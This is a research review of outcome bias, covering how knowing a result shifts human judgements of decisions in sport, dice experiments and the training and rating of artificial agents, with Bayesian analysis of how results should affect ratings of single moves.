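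Fischhoff found that knowing the result also changed how people weighed facts. His students rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. One statement was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. It scored 4.28 among students who weren't told the result, 5.78 among those who read that the British had won and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Students considered the fact more relevant when it could help explain the result they had read. In two of the six versions of the experiment, Fischhoff also asked students how much they had relied on the passage and on outside knowledge. Those who were given a result reported relying more on outside knowledge, which would fit a selective search for reasons.

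In two of their experiments, Baron and Hershey also tested whether a result draws attention to the arguments on one side. A death on the operating table, for instance, might make the risk of death seem a stronger objection to operating. After rating each decision, 41 students rated the importance of arguments for and against it. When a physician had decided on surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments in favour after a success, as predicted. Their ratings of the arguments did not change reliably when the patient had decided, or when the decision was about testing for cancer. In the roulette experiment, ratings of the arguments changed with the result when the man had taken the gamble, but not when he had declined it. Outcome bias appeared in all of these cases, so attention to arguments can explain only part of it. Because the students rated the arguments after the decisions, some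 may also have been justifying a rating they had already given.

A rater who knows from the start that the program won could interpret each move in light of the win as it happens. Neither set of findings quite shows this form of confirmation bias. Fischhoff's students read the passage before they reached the outcome, and the outcome influenced them when they went back to weigh the facts.

### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

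If confirmation bias affects judgements, knowing the result should change the ratings of ambiguous moves more than those of clear ones. Sound inference would also change judgements of ambiguous moves more, so this pattern alone would not establish confirmation bias.

The difference is clearer in odds. For moves that matter equally to the result, a rater who reasons soundly multiplies her odds that the move was good by the same factor, however sure she was beforehand. For a win after an early move, that factor might be 1.08. Confirmation bias also distorts how she assesses the move itself, more so when the move is ambiguous. If knowing about the win makes her see an even-chance move as 60% likely to be good, and she then makes the proper allowance for the win, she ends up at 62%, and her odds have risen by a factor of 1.6. If the move were clear, the win would not change how she assessed it,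 and her odds would rise only by the factor of 1.08.

A researcher who tests this has to allow for the ends of the rating scale. A move that already has the highest rating cannot be rated higher because the game was won, so obviously good or bad moves may seem unaffected by the result only because their ratings are already at the end of the scale. Including obviously bad moves from won games and obviously good moves from lost games helps, because their ratings can still move in the direction of the result.

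A better test is to vary when raters hear the result. Confirmation bias should make the gap between their marks for won and lost games wider if they hear the result before seeing the moves than if they hear it afterwards. Raters who hear it afterwards must not be able to go back through the game before marking, because they could then reread the moves with the result in mind. For a fair comparison, both groups must mark from memory or from the same brief reminder of each move.

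| Explanation | Ambiguous and clear moves | Result before or after watching |
|---|---|---|
| Sound inference | Odds change by the same factor | Same gap |
| Outcome bias | Ratings change by a similar amount | Same gap |
| Hindsight bias | Larger change where the odds were hard to judge | Similar gap |
| Readiness to mark moves good | Marks change mainly on borderline moves | Same gap |
| Confirmation bias | Odds change by a larger factor on ambiguous moves | Wider gap when the result comes first |

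These predictions are simplified, and several mechanisms may operate at once. The entry for hindsight bias is the least certain, because a rater who knows the result may start to see it as inevitable while still watching.

In their classic experiments, Fischhoff, Staw, and Baron and Hershey all gave people the result after the events or the description, so a result can distort judgement even when people learn it late. None of them gave the result first, so their experiments don't show whether learning it earlier would have a larger effect.

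The experiment in which Baron and Hershey's students predicted physicians' competence comes closest to testing the effect of ambiguity. In half of the surgery cases, the students read a single figure for the risk of death. In the others, they read that two equally good studies at the hospital disagreed, putting the risk of the heart operation at 12% and 4%. The average gap between ratings of successful and failed decisions was 2.7 points with a single figure and 3.2 with conflicting figures. For predicted competence, the average gap was 0.9 with a single figure and 7.2 with conflicting figures. Baron and Hershey found no significant difference between the two conditions on either measure, but with only 29 students the experiment could easily have missed one. It also made only the odds ambiguous, since the physician's action was clear and the same in every version. A rater puzzling over an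 odd move in the corner faces a different kind of ambiguity, which none of these experiments tested.

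## Evidence from sport and laboratory games of chance

Some close results in sport depend almost entirely on luck, so they should barely affect how people rate the action. Suppose two footballers shoot from the same spot and both hit the post, but one ball bounces into the goal and the other bounces out. The two kicks may have differed by only a few centimetres, so an observer who thinks the scorer struck the ball much better has little evidence for that except the result.

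A close call can help test for outcome bias even if its result isn't pure luck. Suppose shots that hit the post go in 21% of the time for skilled players and 19% of the time for less skilled players. A goal then multiplies the odds that the player is skilled by about 1.1, so an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the player was skilled should now think there is about a 52.5% chance. If observers' opinions of the scorer rise by much more than that, inference about skill cannot fully explain the rise.

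Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses can help show whether observers are reacting to the result or to how well a team played. In basketball, the two-point difference between losing by one and winning by one should be about as informative about the team's play as the two-point difference between winning by three and winning by five. If an observer's opinion jumps between a one-point loss and a one-point win but hardly changes between a three-point win and a five-point win, the jump is probably a reaction to the win itself. Economists call a comparison across such a threshold a regression discontinuity design.

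### Lucky goals and penalty shoot-outs

Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared shots that went in off the goal frame with shots from similar places on the pitch that hit the frame and stayed out. They wrote in The Conversation that their data covered more than 13,000 such shots. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked, players who scored got significantly more playing time in the next match, and higher ratings from journalists and fans, than players whose shots stayed out.

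A lucky goal helped a player more if it was critical to the result of the match. It also helped up-and-coming players more than established ones, which suggests that people took the goal as evidence of talent. People know less about a new player, so real evidence should change their opinion of him more. But they were wrong to treat a bounce off the post as evidence. Gauriot and Page describe this as a violation of Holmström's informativeness principle, because the evaluation depends on something that carries no information about the player.

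The main threat to this conclusion is that the goals may not have been entirely lucky. A ball that hits the inner edge of the post is more likely to go in than one that hits the front, and better players might hit the inner edge slightly more often. Matching shots by where the player stood does not control for this. The researchers found no significant difference in average performance between players who scored off the post and those who didn't, which makes a large gap in skill unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

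A higher rating for a player who scored a lucky goal isn't necessarily a mistake, because a journalist who gives him 8 out of 10 may be rating what he contributed to the match, and a lucky goal still counts. The extra playing time is harder to excuse, because a coach choosing next week's team should care about how the player is likely to perform, although the coach might also think that scoring gives a player confidence.

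A penalty shoot-out avoids part of this problem because it happens after the play that people are rating. When a knockout match ends level, the teams take turns at penalty kicks to decide the winner. In *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance*, Kausel, Ventura and Rodríguez (2019) used such matches to look for outcome bias in player ratings, relying on earlier research suggesting that the result of a shoot-out is unrelated to how the teams played during the match. If so, players who win the shoot-out should not get higher ratings for their play during the match than players who lose it. Kausel and colleagues present the ratings as evidence that people give the result unwarranted weight.

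Their conclusion assumes that ratings should reflect only the match and not the shoot-out. A player who misses his penalty has performed worse in one respect, and a goalkeeper who saves two has performed better, so a rater who counts those kicks may be judging fairly. The cleanest comparison would include only players who took no part in the shoot-out.

Skill and nerve can also affect who wins a penalty shoot-out. Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta (2008) examined 2,731 kicks from 262 shoot-outs and found that the team kicking first had a systematic advantage, which they attribute to psychological pressure. This makes a shoot-out less like a lottery, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the test for outcome bias, because a coin toss decides the order of kicking and so the advantage of going first is itself luck. A stricter test would compare the ratings of players whose teams kicked first with those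 of players whose teams kicked second, since the toss can't reflect anything that happened during the match.

### Coaches after narrow wins and losses

Coaches have more to lose than journalists and fans from being wrong about a player, because they can lose games, and they also know far more about their teams. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied how coaches in the NBA, the main North American professional basketball league, changed their starting line-ups between games. They used data from over 20,000 games, as Price explained in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point had won nearly the same share of their previous five games as teams that won by one point, and the two groups went on to win nearly the same share of their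 next five.

Brigham Young University's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports that coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, a relative increase of 33% rather than 17%. The university may have counted a wider range of margins as narrow. Both figures show more changes after narrow losses, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers estimated that these hasty changes caused about one extra loss per team each season.

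A second test used luck in the opponents' free throws, which a coach cannot control. In basketball, a player who has been fouled often gets these shots, and the other team cannot block them. A team takes about 25 per game and makes about 75% of them. When the opponents made 80% instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters in the next game. The effect is small, but the difference is worth only 2.5 points and usually won't decide the game. Betting markets could not predict which team would be luckier with free throws, which supports treating the difference as chance.

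The main problem with this evidence is that a coach may change his starters after a narrow loss even if he thinks he picked the right team. Team owners often fire coaches for losing, so he may want to show that he is doing something. In that case, the owner or the fans, rather than the coach, would be overreacting.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) studied American football coaches and set out a mathematical model of the bias. The coach has two possible plans and has to judge which is better from P, the final margin of points. Leaving aside the chance that the better plan changes between games, the model comes to

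odds after a win = odds before × [Pr(P | right plan) / Pr(P | wrong plan)] × k

The coach multiplies his odds by k after a win and divides them by k after a loss. A coach who reasons soundly has k = 1, because the margin already includes all the information in the win or loss. A biased coach has a larger k, so he counts the result twice. Suppose k is 1.5, the coach begins with even odds, and a narrow margin is no evidence either way. He will be 60% sure of his plan after a one-point win and 40% sure after a one-point loss, so he will keep the plan if he wins and drop it if he loses.

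A confident coach can have the same bias without it changing his decisions. If he starts 90% sure of his plan, a one-point loss with k = 1.5 lowers him to 86%, and he keeps the plan. A researcher who looked only at his decisions would see no bias. Rating moves only as good or bad can hide a rater's bias in the same way.

To test the model, Lefgren and colleagues used 5,661 games from 25 seasons and measured strategy by the share of attacking plays in which a team tried to pass the ball. Among teams that passed 10 percentage points more than average in a game decided by six points or fewer, losers passed about 1.5 percentage points more than average in the following game and winners about 2.5, so winners changed their strategy less. Winning a close game was a poor guide to the next result, as winners were only 1.8 percentage points more likely than losers to win the following week, a difference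 that was not statistically significant.

As the model predicts, teams that had won all their games in the first half of the season were about as likely to keep their strategy after a narrow loss as after a narrow win. Teams that had lost all their games stuck to their strategy after a narrow win but not after a narrow loss. Coaches also reacted as much to results that the betting odds had predicted as to surprises, and they revised their attacking strategy even when the defence was to blame for the loss.

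The football data are harder to interpret because the score during a game affects how often a team passes. A team that is behind late in the game needs points quickly and may have no alternative to passing. The share of passes in a lost game may therefore be a poorer measure of the coach's intended strategy, so his strategy could look less persistent after a loss even if he hadn't changed his mind. Restricting the comparison to close games reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The basketball study is less vulnerable because a coach chooses his starters before the game begins.

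In *Replication*, Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023) confirmed that NBA coaches change their line-ups more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins. They also found outcome bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although in some cases it had weakened over time.

Pressure from owners probably isn't the whole explanation, because people with nobody to impress make the same mistake. Lefgren and colleagues describe an experiment by Ratner and Herbst (2005) in which students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Most chose the better one, then learned how it had performed and chose again. Of the unlucky students, 23% switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of the lucky ones. The students also rated their first decision more favourably when it had turned out well.

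### When the judge can see the agent's effort

In all the sports studies, the result arguably revealed a little about the player or the plan. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) ruled this out with a laboratory game. One participant, the principal, could win $6 on the simulated roll of a die but began with only one winning number. Another, the agent, had $13 and could buy the principal up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. If the agent bought x numbers, the principal's chance of winning was (1 + x)/6. The principal could then take up to $4 from the agent as punishment, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken.

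The principal always saw how many numbers the agent had bought. In one condition she also saw the result of the roll before deciding on the punishment, and in the other she saw it only afterwards. Each condition had 33 principals, who played 13 rounds with agents who changed at random. In the last round, every principal saw the result before deciding. All participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing.

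Among principals who saw the result first, a win reduced the punishment by $0.67 on average, for the same number of purchases. Each number the agent bought reduced it by $0.36. A win therefore had almost as much effect as two purchased numbers, even though the agent could not influence the roll after making his purchases.

The outcome gave the principal no information about the agent that could justify this difference. Unlike a football rater, who has to estimate how good a shot was, the principal knew exactly what the agent had done and how much it had improved her chances. The researchers also didn't have to argue that the result was luck, as they would with the bounce of a football, because they had built the luck into the game. For any given number of purchases, a win was equally likely whether the agent was generous or mean by nature. The likelihood ratios for the agent's action and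 character are both exactly 1. A principal could still doubt that the computer rolled the die fairly, but that would be a reason to suspect the researchers, not the agent.

Because the other condition hid the result, the experiment can also help show whether wins reduce punishment, losses increase it, or both. For an agent who bought two numbers, the most common choice, Brownback and Kuhn's estimates imply an average punishment of about $1.27 after a visible loss, $0.60 after a visible win and $1.00 when the result was hidden. Both effects seem to have occurred, but the average for hidden results is too imprecise to be sure.

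Hiding the result also seemed to make principals give more weight to effort. Each purchased number reduced the punishment by $0.57 when principals could not see the roll and by $0.36 when they could. The evidence for this 58% difference is weak (p = 0.08), and weaker still (p = 0.13) when the analysis accounts for the researchers assigning whole sessions to one condition or the other.

A principal who has just lost may punish out of disappointment or resentment at being poorer than the agent, so punishment may not reflect only a judgement of the agent. Brownback and Kuhn therefore recruited 99 outsiders online to decide on punishments in the same game. The outsiders had no stake in the roll and had to pay for any punishment from their own $3.50. A win still reduced the punishment by $0.28, and each purchased number reduced it by $0.20, so luck counted for as much as 1.4 purchased numbers.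 Disappointment can't explain the effect of a win on the outsiders' decisions, but a wish to even out the other two players' winnings might. The outsiders were, however, the poorest of the three.

Another 100 people saw what an agent bought in one round and whether the principal won, then guessed the agent's average purchase over all 13 rounds. They earned a bonus for a close guess, so they had a reason to ignore the outcome. They still guessed 0.16 numbers higher on average when the principal had won. Each additional number they saw the agent buy raised their guess by 0.46.

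Brownback and Kuhn conclude that luck affects people's beliefs about the agent, which in turn affect how they punish him. But something besides a mistaken view of the agent's character seems to have influenced the punishments. In the guesses, a win counted for about a third of a purchased number. If punishment depended on those beliefs alone, a win should have counted for about as much in the punishments, but it counted for 1.4 purchased numbers. The comparison is rough because different people did the two tasks.

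In another version, principals could avoid the bias by choosing not to see the roll before deciding. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost them 25 cents. Agents seemed to understand the effect better. When they could choose whether to reveal the roll, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses.

Other experiments have had different results. Brownback and Kuhn cite McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), who found that only intentions affected how people responded to each other in trust games. They also cite Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), who found that outcomes had less effect when responding cost more. In Brownback and Kuhn's own data, 31 principals who guessed their agents' average purchases guessed 0.11 numbers higher after a win, but with so few people this could easily have been chance (p = 0.22).

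### Single actions and whole performances

These studies differ in how much of an agent's behaviour people were judging.

| Study | What luck affected | What people judged | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauriot and Page | Whether one shot went in | The player's match, and whether to play him in the next one | Whole performance |
| Kausel and colleagues | The shoot-out | The players' performance | Whole performance |
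| Lefgren and colleagues | A narrow win or loss | The coach's own line-up or strategy | One plan for a whole game |
| Ratner and Herbst | The return on an investment | The student's own choice | Single action |
| Brownback and Kuhn, punishments | The roll of a die | One purchase by the agent | Single action |
| Brownback and Kuhn, guesses | The roll of a die | The agent's average purchase | Agent as a whole |

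The football study doesn't show whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a single action. Luck affected one shot, but the journalists and fans rated the player rather than the shot. They could have judged the shot correctly and still given the same ratings by adding credit for the goal. The punishments in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment are the closest to ratings of actions, and it is the only one of these experiments to compare judges who saw the result with judges who didn't. But each agent took only one action per round, so the principal never had to work out which of many actions had led to the win.

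## Ratings of an artificial agent after a win or a loss

In the experiments on sport and dice, people judged other people or their own choices. People also tend to rate a program or robot higher after getting a good result, but a good record can make them judge its next actions more harshly. Researchers have mostly asked people to rate the agent or a complete game, or to train the agent, rather than to rate single moves with and without knowing the result.

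### Judging the agent after the game

*Errare humanum est, perseverare autem diabolicum* (2023) describes an experiment with recorded games of Othello, a board game. In each game, a human expert played against one of two programs, Olivaw or Saio, or against another person. The researchers varied the opponent, who won and who played black. Participants watched the moves and then rated how human-like the opponent seemed. The result of the game affected their ratings.

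*Errare humanum est?* (Lauletta, Biancardi and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier pilot that suggests a reason. Most participants thought that Olivaw was human, and some explained that they took poor moves, and therefore losing, as a sign of a human player. This reasoning could be sound. For example, if people lose to the expert in 60% of games and programs lose in 40%, a loss should raise the probability that an unknown opponent is human from 0.50 to 0.60.

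The Othello finding is hard to apply to move ratings. A game that the expert won contains different moves from one that he lost, so participants may have been reacting to the play rather than to the outcome. Human-likeness is also different from skill, and a loss could make a player seem more human but less skilled.

A scripted agent makes the same moves whether its partner wins or loses, so differences in its ratings can't be due to different moves. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot scouted buildings for a human partner. The robot entered each building first and recommended whether the partner should wear protective gear. A partner who entered a dangerous building without gear died in the game, but the incentives also rewarded speed. The robot's sensor readings and recommendations, including the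 wrong ones, came in a fixed sequence, so people who worked with the same version of the robot got different results only because they made different choices about when to follow it.

Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales. The benevolence questions included whether the robot was concerned about the participant's welfare. Gurney and colleagues controlled for the version of the robot and how often each person had followed it. They found that benevolence ratings were about 0.30 points higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in correct choices in one experiment (199 people) and 0.45 points higher in the other (159 people).

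The findings on ability and integrity were less consistent. Ratings of ability rose with correct choices in the second experiment, but adding people's choices to the statistical model did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.08). Only 78 people completed the ability questions in the first experiment, too few for a useful test. Ratings of integrity rose with correct choices in the first experiment but not in the second.

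The robot had behaved no better toward the people who chose well than toward those who chose badly. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's mood may have affected their ratings, or that people who did badly found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The ratings can also be read more charitably. If two people follow the robot equally often and one makes two more correct choices, she must have followed one more sound recommendation and one fewer bad one. People with better results had therefore suffered less from the robot's mistakes, and it isn't absurd to hold a robot responsible for the harm its advice did to you, even if everyone else got the same advice. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad results at random, so people who chose well may have differed in other ways, such as paying more attention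 to the robot's explanations.

The same problem affects *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), in which 21 chess players each played one full game with an AI partner. On every turn, one partner named a type of piece and the other chose a move with it. The human decided who took which role. The AI was Maia, a chess program that imitates human play, including its errors. The teams won 13 games, lost 4 and drew 4.

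On a scale from 0 to 6, players who won rated their trust in their partner at 3.36 on average, and the rest rated it at 2.44. With so few games, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 2.10). Winners also gave higher ratings for satisfaction, team cohesion and how well their partner's moves matched their own plans. Only the difference in cohesion (2.82 against 1.94) was statistically significant (p = 0.025), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four scales.

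Even a clear gap would not establish outcome bias, because the AI helped to produce the results. Maia always played at a rating of 1500, roughly that of an intermediate club player, while the human players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. Each human faced an opponent with a rating close to their own. A player rated 400 had a partner far stronger than the opponent, so her team was likely to win and she had good reason to trust her partner. A player rated 2200 had a partner who was the weakest player in the game.

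The interviews suggest that some players formed their opinion of the AI well before the end of the game, apparently because of a few memorable moves. One started restricting the AI's options after an early move that lost a knight, and another became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. But the players gave these accounts after the game, so the result may have influenced which moves they remembered.

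### When a good record lowers the next rating

People can also rate an agent lower because it did well earlier. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on the green squares. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

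Each dog made three scripted walks. On the first two, "bad" dogs walked straight through the green squares, "alright" dogs avoided them but took a detour, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The first step of that walk was identical in all three groups, but the average feedback was +9.8 for bad dogs, −18.3 for alright dogs and −10.8 for good dogs. Only the differences between the bad dogs and each of the other groups were statistically significant.

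MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage. Because it compares an action with the agent's usual play, the same action can be an improvement for one agent and a step backwards for another. In the invented four-in-a-row position where the opponent has three in a row, blocking wins 40% of the time and playing elsewhere wins 10%. The advantage of the block depends on how often the program blocks:

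| How often the program blocks | V(s) | Q(s, block) | A(s, block) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Two thirds of the time | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Always | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

A trainer who gives feedback in proportion to the advantage will praise the block highly at first and stop once the agent has learned it. She may also reward a mediocre action when it improves on a bad habit, then punish the same action after the agent has learned a better one. MacGlashan and colleagues consider these useful teaching strategies. They designed a training method called COACH, which treats human feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours.

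The explanation doesn't fit the data perfectly. If a dog always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is zero, yet these dogs received the most negative average feedback. Their trainers may have been punishing them for failing to improve, or comparing the detour with the best route rather than with the dog's usual one.

Whether this kind of shift is a mistake depends on what the trainer is supposed to be rating. Her rating should depend on the earlier walks if she is judging whether the step was better than the dog's usual behaviour, but not if she is judging whether it was the best step available.

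A related pattern, called a contrast effect, appears when people judge one performance straight after another and their judgement shifts away from the earlier one. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, looked for contrast effects in ratings of programs that played the Atari video games Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout. They recruited 900 people for six randomised experiments. After they removed people who failed a comprehension check, the groups in their main comparisons totalled 658 people.

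Each person watched two clips and rated each one from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The second clip, the target, showed an agent of moderate skill. The first showed a beginner, an expert or, in the control group, another moderate agent. Each clip showed a complete game, so people rated whole trajectories, although Ramesh and colleagues call them actions.

In all three games, people rated the target higher than the control group did if they had just watched a beginner, and lower if they had just watched an expert. Based on the reported test statistics, a randomly chosen person from the beginner group gave a higher rating than one from the control group 66% to 69% of the time, counting ties as half. A person from the control group gave a higher rating than one from the expert group 63% to 66% of the time. The control group's ratings were for its first clip and the other groups' ratings were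 for their second, but order alone cannot explain why the ratings shifted in opposite directions.

The clips hid the game score. Ramesh and colleagues repeated the Pong experiment with the score visible, and people who had watched a beginner still overrated the target, but the drop in ratings after watching an expert was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). Because this was a separate experiment with new participants, it doesn't establish that a visible score weakens the contrast. Hiding the score in Pong also doesn't fully hide the result, since viewers can see which side misses the ball.

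Contrast was also less clear for agents from late in training. When the target was a Pong agent 80% through its training, the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.24). Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this agent looked almost the same as the expert. That could explain why watching an expert didn't lower the agent's ratings, but not why watching a beginner didn't raise them. The ratings may already have been close to the top of the scale.

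To estimate the harm to training, the researchers replaced the human trainer with a formula. It imitated a trainer who becomes harder to please by multiplying the game's own reward by a number between 0 and 1 that shrank as the agent's best score rose. In Breakout, average performance at the end of training fell from 24.2 to 0.3 when the multiplier shrank exponentially with each new best score. In Beam Rider, however, a multiplier that shrank linearly, and changed only halfway through training, roughly doubled performance from 489 to 989. The formula assumes that the trainer's standards keep rising throughout training, but the human experiments measured only a shift from one clip to the next.

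### Beliefs about ability and a visible score

An agent's record can also change which of two actions people prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a self-driving car that obeyed traffic laws and safely overtook a slower car. Others saw a car that drifted across lanes and crashed into obstacles, and a control group saw neither video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that could end badly if the car carried it out imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

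People who had seen the unsafe car preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used 46 people per group and included only answers for which they reported extremely high confidence. The unsafe video showed bad driving and a crash, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the crash from that of the driving.

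These preferences may be reasonable, because an action's value depends on what the agent does next. For example, a risky move in four-in-a-row might give a strong program a 70% chance of winning but a weak one only 30%, because the weak program often makes mistakes afterwards. If a safer move gives the strong program a 50% chance and the weak one 40%, the risky move is better only for the strong program. A rater therefore needs some idea of the program's ability to judge which move is better.

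Dandekar and colleagues therefore argue that raters should consider what the trained agent will realistically be able to do, instead of assuming that it will play perfectly. They tested this with simulated raters and an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When half of the agent's moves were random, its average return was −7.4 if the raters assumed that error rate and −8.5 if they assumed no errors. When none were random, its average return was 7.9 if the raters assumed no errors and 3.5 if they assumed that half of the moves would be random. But when 10% were random, the agent did better with raters who assumed no errors than with raters who assumed the correct rate.

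People can also watch an agent's performance while they train it. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues had 51 people teach a program to play Tetris by pressing one key to reward its latest placement of a piece and another to punish it. One group saw a bar graph of how many lines the program had cleared in its current and past games, a second saw a graph of the program's uncertainty about its choices, and a control group saw no graph.

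*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, an earlier report by Li, Hung and colleagues on the same experiment, found that trainers who saw the performance graph spent 220% more time training than the control group and gave 165% more feedback. Their programs then cleared an average of 1,241.8 lines per game, compared with 926.5 for the control group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave 390% more feedback than the control group, but their programs cleared an average of only 645.1 lines, which also wasn't significantly different from the control group.

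Li and colleagues interpret this using the management maxim "you get what you measure". Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph may have tried to shrink its bars instead of improving the program's play. Any feedback could shrink the bars. Trainers who saw the performance graph concentrated their feedback on similar board positions, while those who saw the uncertainty graph spread theirs more widely.

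This experiment suggests that displaying results can influence which actions people choose to rate, as well as how they rate them. A training set could therefore be skewed towards certain positions even if every rating in it were correct. The experiment did not test the effect of hiding results, because the control group also watched the games and could see lines disappear. More feedback is also not necessarily more accurate.

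### Why the effects go in opposite directions

Whether a result raises or lowers a rating seems to depend partly on whether it came from the performance being rated. The chess players had just finished a game with the partner they were rating, so a win could raise the rating by serving as evidence about that partner or by putting the players in a good mood. The virtual dog's trainers and the Atari viewers were judging a new performance and could compare it with an earlier one. The new performance looked worse to them when the earlier one had been better.

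The timing can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier success is also evidence of skill, which should raise the rating. Contrast with that success should lower it, so the rating depends on which effect is stronger. Contrast should have the stronger effect when raters can easily see how good the new performance is, because they then have less need to rely on the agent's record than when the moves are hard to judge. The Atari viewers could see fairly well how each agent was doing, which may be why contrast had the stronger effect on their ratings.

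The wording of the question also affects the rating. Asking "How good is this program?" encourages the rater to consider all its games together, so a good earlier game should raise her rating, whereas asking "Did the program do well this time?" encourages her to compare this game with the last one, so a good earlier game could lower it.

None of these experiments varied both the earlier result and the current one. A researcher could do so by showing raters two games by the same program. The first would end in either a win or a loss, and a coin toss at the halfway point would decide the second. If this explanation is right, winning the toss should raise ratings of the second game, and winning the first game should lower them when the moves are easy to judge.

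### Why an agent's rating cannot replace ratings of its moves

A correct rating of an agent can still be a poor guide to its individual moves. Suppose a rater correctly judges that one program is strong and another is weak. The strong one plays good moves 80% of the time and the weak one 50%. If she marks all the strong program's moves good and all the weak program's moves bad, she will be wrong about 20% of the strong program's moves and 50% of the weak one's, or 35% overall if both made the same number of moves. She would have made as many errors by marking every move good without looking at either program.

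Trainers can't use such marks to tell which of a program's moves to change. The program missed an immediate win by playing A4, but that move would get the same mark as the one that completed the row a turn later.

The rating of the agent can even be the opposite of the rating of its action. A trainer whose dog has twice walked through the green squares has good reason to think it badly trained, but on average these trainers rewarded its first step on the detour. Using a low rating of the dog as the rating of that step would have punished the dog just as it began to improve.

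The size of an outcome effect on ratings of an agent doesn't predict the size of the effect on ratings of its moves either. Gurney and colleagues' participants may have rated the robot as more benevolent because they were in a good mood, and still have recognised each wrong recommendation as wrong. Conversely, a chess player might keep a low opinion of a partner after a win because of the lost knight, yet rate its other doubtful moves more favourably because the team won. A researcher who measured only trust would then find no effect of the win, although it had changed the ratings of several moves.

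## Ratings of single moves in simple and complex environments

Searches of the preprint literature found no experiment, in either a simple or a complex environment, that compared ratings of an artificial agent's moves when raters could see the result and when they could not. One may exist elsewhere, but for now there is only indirect evidence on whether a win changes the ratings and whether complexity matters.

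In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people browsed recordings of tasks, such as putting a tissue roll in a bathtub, and marked the moments that looked like progress or a step backwards. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 recordings, about 14 per recording. Each mark rates a single moment, but a rater who can browse freely may know whether the task succeeded before marking anything.

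The evaluators in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) knew the results because they read complete records of the games, in which players with secret roles try to work out who is on which side. They scored each game as a whole, rather than single moves, from 1 to 5 on qualities such as strategic correctness. The researchers told them to judge beliefs by the evidence available at the time, and not to give a high score just because the good side had won. Fischhoff's students could not set a result aside when he asked them to, so this sensible advice may not have worked.

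*RLHS* (2025) compared people's opinions before and after they learned the consequences. Participants used a chatbot to gather information about products, and their satisfaction with one version of it fell sharply once they saw the outcome (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). But they were rating the whole interaction rather than a single move, and the outcome was good evidence about that interaction, since a buyer who discovers that her purchase lacks the feature she wanted has learned something about the chatbot's advice.

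*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes studies of outcome bias in which people rate a decision, learn the outcome and rate the decision again. Researchers could use a similar design for single moves and compare each person's two ratings. However, people may repeat their first rating to look consistent, or change it because they guess what the experiment is about.

The closest experiment is still the one by MacGlashan and colleagues, in which trainers rated the same step differently depending on how the virtual dog had walked before. However, the experiment varied the dog's earlier behaviour rather than the trainers' knowledge of the outcome, and the trainers rated the step before the walk had ended.

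### Why complexity could push either way

There are good arguments both for and against predicting that the result affects ratings more in complex environments. A rater in a complex environment is unsure how good a move was, so she may rely more on the result. But complexity often weakens the link between a single move and the result, so she should rely on it less. In a simple environment, she can see how good the move was, so knowing the result may change her rating little.

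Bayes' rule shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that good and bad moves are equally common, and that a rater judges a move good before she hears the result. Her judgement might be right 99% of the time in an easy position and 60% of the time in a hard one. The move might be decisive, so that the agent wins 90% of the time after a good move and 30% after a bad one, or it might barely matter, with figures of 52% and 48%. The probability she should then give to the move being good is:

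| Her own judgement is right | Importance of the move | After a win | After a loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | Decisive | 0.997 | 0.934 | 6 points |
| 99% of the time | Slight | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.2 points |
| 60% of the time | Decisive | 0.82 | 0.18 | 64 points |
| 60% of the time | Slight | 0.62 | 0.58 | 4 points |

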